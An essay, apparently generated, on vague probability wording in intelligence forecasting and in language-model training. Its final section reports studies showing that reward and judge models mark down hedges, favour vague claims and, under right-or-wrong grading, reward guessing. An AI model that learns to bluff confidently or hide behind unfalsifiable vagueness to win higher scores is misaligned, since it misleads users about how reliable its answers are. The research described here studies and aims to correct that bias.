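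Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, took 99 questions from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports were well regarded, and analysts from several agencies had contributed to each. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports served as readers. They were busy, and no question had more than four readers.

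For each question, a reader first gave her own probability, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. The researchers compared the implied probability with the market price on the day she submitted her answer. The market was more accurate, with an average absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports.

The market had more recent news than the reports, because questions reached it between 13 and 237 days after the report came out. If that news had produced the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. But when Stastny and Lehner grouped the questions by delay, the lead was 0.170 for the shortest delays and only 0.017 for the longest. Asking readers to take later events into account reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

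Turning a report into a question could also have made the report look worse than it was. Stastny and Lehner illustrate this with an invented report in which analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence. The matching question is whether two groups will fight a battle that kills at least 100 of their members within a week, including at least ten on each side. The risk could rise as the analysts predicted without such a battle occurring.

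The agencies that produced the reports reviewed the questions, which should have removed the worst mismatches. Stastny and Lehner also left 28 questions vague, such as whether "elements of" a group would "seek to confront" a militia. The market still led by 0.127 on those, so the precise wording can't explain the whole gap.

Neither the market nor the reports did well in absolute terms. According to the study's calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "no" to every question would have given an average absolute error of about 0.18, far lower than the market's. The reports implied a chance of around 70 percent for 24 of the events, but only eight of those happened. The market put 15 events in that range, and four happened.

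### How much came from the readers?

Stastny and Lehner suspected that readers' own beliefs might influence the probabilities they imputed to a report. If so, when readers on average took a report to imply a 40 percent chance, a reader who privately thought the chance was 30 percent would be more likely than others to read the report as implying less than 40. Of the imputed probabilities, 61 percent fell on the same side of the average as the reader's own forecast, and 39 percent fell on the other side. Stastny and Lehner called this a small effect and concluded that readers had done "a reasonable job" of putting their views aside.

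David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, disagreed in a 2019 commentary, where he reported a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and the ones they imputed. He thought it psychologically implausible that people could state a probability, read a long report, and then ignore the probability they had stated. All the readers had worked in that order, and none had been asked to read a report twice to check whether their answers were consistent.

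He also calculated Brier scores, which the table below sets beside the absolute errors from the original study.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Imputed, allowing for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading | not reported | 0.150 |

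Individual readers' Brier scores were about as good as the market's before they opened the report. Their updated forecasts scored better than the market's, though the difference could have been due to chance. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with five analysts who happened not to trade in it. The analysts' skill varied widely. The average Brier scores for their own forecasts ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a different five might have made the reports look much better or worse.

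Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, answered the point about correlation with an analogy. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a forecast from a website, the two sets of numbers will correlate strongly because both are high in summer. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny also compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers' forecasts. From these figures they estimated, very roughly, that leaked beliefs accounted for 12 percent of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

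That seems a fair answer to Mandel's figure of 0.52, but 12 percent may be too low. Lehner and Stastny assumed that leaked beliefs could not produce a correlation between different readers. Leaked beliefs could do so if the readers shared them, and five analysts in the same profession who followed the same news probably did. Part of the 0.26 might therefore also be leakage.

They did not address Mandel's stronger finding, that single readers matched the market. They still suggested that the market may have won because it combined many independent opinions, but this is hard to maintain if single readers did equally well. The market does look better than the readers on absolute error, but that isn't a proper scoring rule, so Mandel's comparison deserves more weight.

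Lehner and Stastny also defended the result by arguing that a report has no "correct" probability for readers to get wrong. An author who wrote "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact. Even if she had a number in mind, Lehner and Stastny saw no reason to judge the report by something she didn't write. On this view, leaked beliefs do not invalidate the result and may help to explain it.

The results support only the narrower claim that the market was more accurate than these five people's interpretations of the reports. That matters to an official who has to act on a report, but it doesn't show that the market's traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports.

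In 37 cases, a reader moved her probability away from the one she thought the report implied. One reader, for instance, started at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75, and ended at 25. These changes improved the reader's forecast 32 times and made it worse five times. The sample is small, but the results suggest that readers could learn from an analyst's account of a situation while rejecting the conclusion.

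### Canadian forecasts that already had numbers

Canadian analysts avoided much of this difficulty by recording their own probabilities. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied a division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, its 15 analysts added probabilities to forecasts in their internal drafts, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", and removed them from the finished reports. Outside experts then judged what had happened.

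The 1,514 forecasts that could be scored had a Brier score of 0.074, and 94 percent of them were on the right side of 50 percent. Their calibration error, 0.016, was almost the same as that of Lehner's 14 documents, but their discrimination was higher, at 0.182 compared with 0.066. The Canadian analysts were somewhat underconfident, especially on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

The two studies scored different forecasts, and the Canadian ones may have been easier, so comparing them does not establish that analysts know far more than their wording conveys. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and that 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. Experts classified 55 percent of the questions as "harder", but only after the events, and Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" The Good Judgment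 Project's best teams achieved similar scores over similar periods.

Vague wording also kept many Canadian forecasts out of the main results. The analysts had made 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Although the division asked for numbers, about 16 percent of these forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which it considered too imprecise to express as a number. About a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. That left about two-thirds of the forecasts to score.

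Mandel and Barnes tested how much these exclusions mattered. When they counted every "could" and "might" as 50 percent, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still very good. When they included the unclear outcomes, it rose to 0.090. The second test was lenient because they coded each unclear outcome as 0.5. A 90 percent forecast then scores 0.16, although it would score 0.81 if the event had not happened.

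They also found that few of the numbers fell between 40 and 60 percent, and argued that analysts who only wanted to play it safe would have made more forecasts in that range. This is reasonable evidence against widespread evasion, but forecasts that said "could" or "might" were not given numbers, and some of them may have belonged in that range.

### Whose forecast gets the score?

The Canadian records contain both the analyst's number and the words that officials eventually saw, so the two can be compared, which imputation alone doesn't allow. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy would fall substantially if officials relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. An imputed probability depends on how a reader interprets the forecast, so the resulting score partly reflects that interpretation.

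Averaging readers' interpretations before scoring can hide the error their disagreement adds, making a confusing sentence look better than it was to the people who used it. Suppose one reader takes a sentence to mean 20 percent and another takes it to mean 80 percent. Their average is 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, as if the analyst had written "an even chance", though neither reader took it that way. Scored separately, one reading gets 0.04 and the other 0.64, for a worse average of 0.34.

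Disagreement between readers is itself worth reporting. Lehner and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that a forecast was largely meaningless if readers infer very different probabilities from it. By that standard, many of the reports in the market study had a serious problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the imputed probabilities were 50 percentage points or more apart.

Wide disagreement about what a sentence meant shows that it was unclear, but not whether the analyst was honestly imprecise or noncommittal. Telling the two apart requires recording the analyst's probability before the event, as the Canadian division did.

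Lehner and Stastny suggest that analysts could try the method on their own drafts. If an analyst means 30 percent but test readers say 60, the analyst can change the sentence before it reaches the president.

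## Why vague wording survived the tournaments

In January 2015, during the last season of the forecasting tournament, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" in its products. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes the memo. Three days before the memo, James Clapper had signed the version of Directive 203 that tied words to percentages. The DIA had tried printing percentages in 1976, but its new guidance listed 34 approved terms instead. Ten of them, including "may", "could" and "possible", were for cases where the analyst had not determined the likelihood.

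Analysts might avoid numbers because they fear blame, because they think numbers would imply too much precision, or because they believe words serve readers better. One analyst can have all of these motives, and any of them can lead to the same wording.

### What became of the tournament and the market

Issues in Science and Technology describes a National Research Council report, sponsored by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which recommended that analysts routinely give probabilities precise enough to check against events. Directive 203 stopped short of requiring this.

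The tournament ended in 2015 because its sponsor, IARPA, funds research projects for fixed terms, not because of its results. The classified prediction market lasted until 2020. Directive 203 never required analysts to consult the market's prices or to explain why a report differed from them, so analysts could ignore the market without penalty.

The methods have survived mostly outside American intelligence reports. Good Judgment Inc turned the winning team's approach into a business, and the British government opened an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. In November 2026, Jackisch published a proposal to give customers a single probability. This is a sign of interest within Germany's foreign intelligence service, but not evidence that the service works this way.

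### Fear of being graded

The most direct evidence that analysts avoid numbers to protect themselves comes from Canada. Alan Barnes ran the division whose analysts put probabilities in their drafts and removed them from the finished reports. According to Dhami, Barnes observed in 2015 that Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers because they found it hard to calculate probabilities for the events they assessed and worried that numbers would give a false sense of precision. They also worried that managers would use the numbers to grade them, since anyone can test a number with a Brier score.

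Barnes knew the analysts and had no obvious reason to invent an unflattering motive for them. But fear of grading was only one of the reasons he noted, and nobody has measured how much it mattered compared with the others. The analysts still gave numbers when their division asked for them. Their estimates were accurate and somewhat underconfident, so most analysts had little to fear from being scored.

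Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested how people use a verbal probability scale when they have a stake in the answer. He chose an accounting setting because accountants often have reasons to prefer one conclusion. Suppose a finance director who would rather not report a likely loss calls it "somewhat possible". If the loss occurs, he can say that the phrase always allowed for a serious risk, which he could not say about "10 percent".

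Piercey's experiment supported his prediction that people would rely on this option to redefine their words later. Their verbal assessments were more biased than their numerical ones, yet they considered the verbal ones easier to justify. Vague wording may therefore hide a judgment from critics and also make it worse, because the author feels freer to believe what suits him. The experiment does not show that people choose words so that they can redefine them later, and accountants with a preferred answer may behave differently from intelligence analysts who only want to avoid trouble.

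### Blame for misses and blame for false alarms

Analysts have good reason to expect blame whether they understate a threat or overstate it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that critics blamed the American agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for reading too much into the evidence about Iraq's weapons. They call this alternating blame "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it changes which errors an agency makes without making it more accurate.

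Suppose an office watches 200 authoritarian governments, half of which will fall. It warns about 84 of the governments that fall and 50 of those that survive. Critics complain about the false alarms, so the office demands stronger evidence before issuing a warning. It then warns about only 16 of the governments that survive, but also about only 50 of those that fall. It makes 66 errors under either standard. (These figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for each group, with the centres one standard deviation apart.) If the office got better at telling the two groups apart, doubling the distance between the centres, it could warn about 84 of the governments that fall and only 16 of those that survive.

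Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency expecting blame in either case does best to make its estimates as informative as it honestly can, but also as hard to refute as it can get away with. They invent a typical example, in which the North Korean regime will "quite likely" continue its threats, but a change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" towards either confrontation or conciliation. The agency could claim to have been right whether North Korea attacked Seoul, opened its economy or did nothing new.

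Officials give reasons other than self-protection for avoiding numbers. They argue that numbers would imply more rigour than they intend, that words better reflect uncertainty, and that probabilities do not apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers reject the first two arguments, because an analyst who means anything from 10 to 70 percent could write that range. They take the third more seriously, since nobody has a table of past cases that gives the chance of a third-generation succession in North Korea. But they reply that scoring many such forecasts together would still show how well calibrated the analysts are.

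Tetlock and Mellers find it hard not to see the agencies' resistance as obfuscation, because the agencies had known since Kent's time that probability words were ambiguous. This goes further than their evidence. They show that vagueness would be a sensible strategy for an agency under attack, but an agency can also keep a bad habit for sixty years because nobody with authority makes it change. Under American military doctrine, for example, planners are supposed to find the action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to work out what that chance is. When General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not address whether the prospect was good enough to justify sending them. He may have had political reasons to leave that out, but he was also writing as the military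 had trained him to.

People who read estimates can also benefit from vagueness. A numerical forecast forces a government to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed attack. Tetlock and Mellers note that few politicians want to be caught tolerating even a small chance of missing a radiological bomb, although zero tolerance would mean acting on every rumour. With a vague warning, they can leave the trade-off unstated and blame the agency afterwards.

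### Process and outcomes

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reached a judgment or for whether it proved right. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers observe that working analysts are often more accountable for following procedures than for accuracy. The agencies assume that good procedure will lead to accuracy. Directive 203 mostly takes this approach, with rules about sources, alternatives and the expression of uncertainty.

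Judging analysts by their process protects them from bad luck. Someone who weighed the evidence well and gave a coup a 20 percent chance should not lose her job because it happened. But it also rewards whatever the reviewer can see on the page. An analyst who cites her sources, discusses two alternatives and concludes that the government "may" fall could satisfy a reviewer without revealing how likely she thinks that is. Managers may also rate reasoning more highly when they agree with its conclusion.

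Accountability for outcomes can encourage either honesty or evasion, depending on how the organisation applies it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated analyst gives each of 20 events an 80 percent chance. She should expect four of them not to happen. If her superiors ignore the successes and investigate every failure, she faces four inquiries even though her forecasts were sound, and she can avoid them all by writing "may". If they instead require numbers and average her Brier scores, where lower is better, she can expect 0.16 for reporting 80 percent and 0.25 for hedging at 50 percent.

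The agencies could have tested whether their procedures worked. Tetlock and Mellers proposed comparing supervisors' ratings of analysts' reasoning with how accurate those analysts later proved to be. They also wrote in 2011 that there was no evidence that the "structured analytic techniques", which the agencies taught all trainees as a way to counter bias, were beneficial. Testing either the ratings or the techniques would have required forecasts clear enough to score, so the vague wording also kept the procedures from being evaluated.

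### Does vague wording deflect blame?

In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) doubts that many analysts are vague for selfish reasons. After speaking with hundreds of practitioners, he came to believe that self-serving vagueness is concentrated among pundits and at the highest levels of government, and that most analysts try to do their jobs rigorously. This is an impression, and people who hedge to protect themselves have little reason to admit it to a researcher, but he has spoken with far more practitioners than most critics have.

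He also distinguishes an analyst's wish to escape blame she deserves from her wish to escape blame for a sound forecast that happened to fail. Critics tend to treat these two kinds of self-protection as one. The second is not purely selfish, because an analyst who unfairly loses officials' trust can no longer help them.

Friedman argues that vague wording may not protect analysts at all. Drawing on experiments and a review of supposed intelligence failures, he suggests that it lets critics make a judgment look worse than it was. For example, the Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs plan a "fair chance" of success. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled knowing that the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work. But David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, took the phrase to mean that the plan should have succeeded, and supporters of the invasion quoted it in their briefing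 papers. Kennedy afterwards complained that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work", which would have been hard to claim if they had written "30 percent".

Similarly, Robert Kennedy remembered the 1962 estimate on Soviet missiles in Cuba as a flat denial, despite its careful qualifications. But the signatories of the letter to Ben Bernanke used their vague wording to defend themselves for years. The difference may be who gets to interpret the words. A columnist can explain in next week's column what he really meant. An intelligence analyst usually can't reply in public, and a president or a congressional committee decides what the estimate meant once the outcome is known. If so, vagueness protects pundits better than it protects analysts, although analysts may still believe it protects them.

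Numbers would not fully protect analysts either, since critics can still treat one unlikely outcome as proof of a bad forecast. To answer them, an analyst needs a scored record of past forecasts.

### The case for words

People have reasons besides avoiding blame to prefer words to numbers. The US National Weather Service almost always uses words when it tweets about the chance of something, even though its forecasters publish numerical probabilities elsewhere and check them against the weather every day. People generally find words easier and more natural, particularly when the uncertainty comes from gaps in their own knowledge rather than from chance.

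This preference is weaker evidence that words help readers. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. Experts may assume that their audience can't handle a figure, but leaving it out can mislead the audience and make the experts look foolish. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most put the chance at around 10 percent. A group of technology experts gave higher figures, perhaps because they had noticed how worried the health experts were. Issues in Science and Technology points out that 10 percent was alarming enough, because respondents expected the disease to kill about 15 percent of those infected. Press coverage left out the probability. When no pandemic came, people who had imagined a 70 percent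 chance could easily conclude that the experts had exaggerated.

Numbers can also become a meaningless routine. A writer for Washington Monthly recalled reading reports from a company whose house style required five or ten probabilities in each. The figures often seemed less carefully considered than the text, and after a few dozen reports the writer began to ignore them, caring much more about who had written the analysis and what evidence they offered. This was sensible, and it suggests that requiring numbers achieves little by itself. But the writer trusted analysts with good track records, and scoring analysts' probabilities is one of the best ways to identify them.

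Even officials who approve numerical scales may distrust the numbers. Clapper, who signed the 2015 directive, recalled in 2018 the debate over whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad. He said the percentages were not particularly meaningful to him because "in the end it's all subjective judgment anyway". Verbal estimates are subjective judgments too. When Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of subjective forecasts from the tournament, accuracy fell, so at least some of the precision was informative.

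### Testing numbers on national security officials

A forecaster's 70 percent may be informative and still do harm if readers trust it too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in August 2015 with 407 students at two American military colleges. Most were officers around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and about a quarter were civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies. The researchers also recruited 3,017 people online.

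In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to foreign security forces. They rated separately, from 1 to 7, how strongly they supported acting and waiting for more information. Some participants read the risks in words and others read them in numbers. In one version of the hostage story, the hostages were "likely", or 65 percent likely, to be in a certain compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely", or 80 percent likely, that special forces could bring them out alive.

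Numbers tended to make people more cautious. If they created an illusion of rigour, they should have made people readier to act. The 199 officials at one college, who read only this version of the hostage story, gave the following average ratings.

| Question | Risks in words | Risks in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Online participants also became more cautious, and their support for action fell by 0.45 points across all the stories. Among the 208 officials at the other college, who read all three stories, support fell by only 0.10 points on average, which could easily be chance. The results are therefore good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but less consistent evidence that numbers make them more cautious.

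Part of the caution may have come from the particular numbers. Readers usually take "likely" to mean about 75 percent and "unlikely", which described the risk of harming civilians, to mean about 20 percent. The numerical version gave 65 and 35 percent instead, so people who read it may have been considering a riskier mission. They could also multiply 65 percent by 80 percent and see that the chance of saving the hostages was only 52 percent, which nobody can do with "likely" and "very likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the caution reflected clearer thinking or a dislike of deciding by numbers.

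The second experiment gave opponents of numbers better support. Participants estimated the probability that each of 35 statements was true. Thirty concerned facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and only five were forecasts. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than officials who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11 percent. With other ways of converting words into numbers, the gap ranged from 4 to 11 percent.

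Overconfidence explains the difference. Officials' answers were 26 points away from 50 percent on average when they used numbers, but only 19 when they used words. Somebody who is nearly sure may start at 100 percent and come down only to 95, but on the verbal scale they can comfortably choose "very likely". The least accurate officials accounted for most of the difference. Those who scored better than the median were about equally accurate with words and numbers.

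The comparison was also slightly unfair to numbers, because the researchers converted the percentages into the same seven categories as the words so that they could score both groups the same way. Anyone who could distinguish a 72 percent chance from an 80 percent chance got no credit for it. Training might reduce the overconfidence, as it did in the tournament, but nobody tested that here. The results suggest that an agency should not ask untrained analysts for percentages without giving them feedback. The DIA did roughly this in the 1970s.

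This experiment provides little evidence about fear of blame. The researchers had considered that people might give more timid answers in numbers to avoid criticism, and they found the opposite, but these officials were answering a survey that their careers did not depend on. Barnes's analysts, whose division kept a record of their numbers, erred towards too little confidence, as one would expect if accountability makes people cautious. However, the two groups answered very different questions.

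### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

American analysts have recently had more obvious reasons to worry about displeasing their superiors. In June 2025 the press obtained a preliminary DIA assessment that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Administration officials dismissed it, partly by noting that the agency had marked it "low confidence", and in August the defense secretary removed the agency's director. The government did not publicly cite the assessment as the reason. But the episode supports Friedman's suspicion about hedging, because officials used the analysts' caution to discredit them.

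People familiar with the results of the CIA ombudsman's annual survey told Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* that significantly more employees had become concerned about political influence on analysis since President Trump returned to office, and that some felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions (quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, 2026). The agency has not published the results, and it is unclear how many people responded, so the most worried employees may have been the most likely to answer. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet.

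These accounts concern slanted conclusions and silence, not probability words. Some frightened analysts will probably also write more vaguely, but vagueness is most useful to an analyst who does not know which error her critics will punish. An analyst who knows what the president wants to hear can protect herself better by writing it plainly, or by not writing at all. To find out whether hedging has increased, researchers would have to compare the wording of reports from before and after January 2025, and most of them are secret.

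## Hedged answers from language models and how graders reward them, 2022 to 2026

Intelligence analysts learn over a career which errors their superiors punish. Developers shape a language model faster and more directly. During training, the model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. If graders favour hedged answers, the model will hedge more.

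The grader may be a person who compares two answers and picks the better one. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would pick, or instruct a general-purpose language model to judge the answers. For questions with known answers, such as arithmetic problems, software can check whether the answer is right.

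A human grader who doesn't know the answer may take "I'm not sure, but" as a sign of honesty or of incompetence. A reward model tends to reproduce whichever judgment was more common among the people whose choices it was trained on. How a judge model scores hedging depends partly on its instructions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 honesty rubric. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3.

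Suppose a confident correct answer gets 5 and a confident wrong answer gets 1. If a model has a 40 percent chance of being right, answering confidently scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 on average, which is less than "I don't know" scores. With a 60 percent chance, the average rises to 3.4, and answering scores better.

### What "likely" means to a model

In 2022, researchers began training models to express their uncertainty in words or numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found 53 relevant papers since then. Much of this work depends on whether models and people mean the same thing by the same words.

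In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven probability words. They asked ten times per word and compared the averages with those Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and gave almost identical figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

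The gap is small for other words. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 in the older studies of people, so the models' figures are about five points higher per word on average. In Kucharski's recent quiz, people's averages for the same two words add up to about 92, which is closer to the models than to the older studies. Part of the apparent gap may therefore depend on which people researchers compare the models with.

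People differ from one another much more than the average model differs from the average person. The middle 80 percent of quiz answers for "likely" spanned 25 points, and Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent. For a reader, "likely" is roughly as ambiguous in a chatbot's answer as in a colleague's email.

Small models were less reliable. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points, the average error expected from always answering 50.

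A model's definition of a word does not show how the model uses it when answering questions. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models attach phrases of uncertainty to their answers, and calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, that probability was 0.355 for "very likely", which people take to mean about 0.853. For "likely" it was 0, compared with 0.655 for people.

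The researchers fitted these scores to the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers, so the scores don't show that "very likely" means 36 percent to the model. A person who says "very likely" and is usually wrong is overconfident, but still knows what the words mean. The scores also can't be literal frequencies, because a score of 0 for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, and three quite different phrases ("very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume") share the same score. The fit used only 300 questions per dataset, so some phrases may have appeared just a few times.

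Their test of whether the phrases are useful is more informative, because it measures how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's phrases their usual human meanings, the result on school mathematics problems was 0.41, so the phrases were misleading. The fitted meanings raised it to about 0.6. On the science questions, however, the human meanings did better than two standard statistical measures of a model's uncertainty.

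### Do hedges appear on the wrong answers?

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, but unhedged answers were wrong 40 percent of the time, so users could not assume that an answer without a hedge was right.

Some of the questions lacked context needed to answer them, much as a vague forecast may leave its event undefined. When the models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52 percent of the time. In just 27 of 471 such answers, they first stated what they had assumed or pointed out what was missing.

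Ulmer and colleagues describe a similar result from March 2025, when the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time but hedged only 7.5 percent of its answers and never declined to answer.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence separately from its wording, which they can rarely do with a human forecaster. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question repeatedly and counted how many replies were compatible with a given answer. If six in ten were compatible, they set the model's confidence at 60 percent and treated "likely" as the right word. They matched words to numbers using the human averages that Vogel and colleagues had pooled.

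They then scored how well the wording matched this confidence, with 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relationship. Three fairly small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55 to 0.59. The researchers then added matching hedges to the models' own answers and trained the models on the results. When the hedges were part of the sentence, scores rose to 0.71 to 0.79. The largest model lost 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the set of questions.

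Before this training, the largest model answered without hedging that Bruce Beresford had directed a film called *Two of Us*. Afterwards it answered, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The wording is strange, but it signals that the user shouldn't rely on the name. A more serious limitation is that the method measures consistency rather than accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it will be trained to call that answer certain.

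### Graders that mark down hedges

A grader meant to reward honest answers should score a correct answer higher when it is stated plainly and a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models do this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They were also on average 22.6 percent less accurate at picking the correct answer when it carried the hedge.

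The researchers tested one standard hedge on five openly available reward models. Leading companies keep their reward models private, so the results do not show how those companies' graders behave. But four of the five models were near the top of a public ranking, so weak or outdated graders alone do not explain the results.

Judge models can make the same mistake even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges decided whether an answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers added hedges that left the content unchanged. The table below shows how often five judges reached the right verdict on answers written by GPT-4.

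| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedging made most judges more likely to reject an answer, right or wrong, so they caught more of the wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and became slightly more lenient. In another test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's answers 58.6 percent of the time when neither set was hedged, but 22.8 percent of the time when the stronger model's answers were hedged. These are old models, and newer judges may do better.

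People did much better at the task with reference answers. Nine people, in groups of three, judged different versions of 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3 percent for plain answers and 87.0 percent for hedged ones. They could ignore the tone because they had the correct answer to compare with. People who rate chatbot answers for training often have no reference answer, so tone may influence them more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more errors in assertive text.

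Marking down a hedge is sometimes reasonable. In an experiment with 210 people, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedges made people less likely to think a message was correct. This helped them tell correct messages from incorrect ones when the researchers hedged only messages they knew to be wrong. It did not help when the AI system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of those 42 hedged messages were correct. Raters who ignore hedges will therefore miss useful warnings, though distrusting every hedge would be unfair to some good answers.

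Users say they want to know how confident a chatbot is. Most users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred percentages to labels such as "high", which fits the older finding that people like to receive probabilities as numbers. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer.

### Vague answers that score well

An answer can be vague without hedging. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the example "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The more specific version is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version sounds just as confident but would be harder to prove wrong.

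The researchers made vague and specific versions of answers to 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of cases. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than the human raters did. Those raters were three of the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing, so the gap might be smaller with independent raters.

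Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well because they are harder to falsify, so people penalise them less when creating the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Training the reward models on extra examples in which the vague answer was marked as worse reduced their preference for vagueness by about 30 percentage points.

Other judges have penalised answers that lacked detail. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B graded a job applicant's answer about handling feedback from teammates: "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." The model gave it a 1, citing a lack of detail. The paper suggests that the tentative "I try to" lowered the score, but the answer does lack detail, so the score may have been fair.

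Hedging and vagueness can therefore affect scores in opposite directions. A grader that marks down "I'm not sure" but rewards broad claims would favour answers that sound confident but commit to very little. However, these studies tested the graders and did not show that models trained with them learn to write this way.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

When graders check answers against a known solution, they usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. Guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10 percent chance, for example, a model can expect 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for "I don't know".

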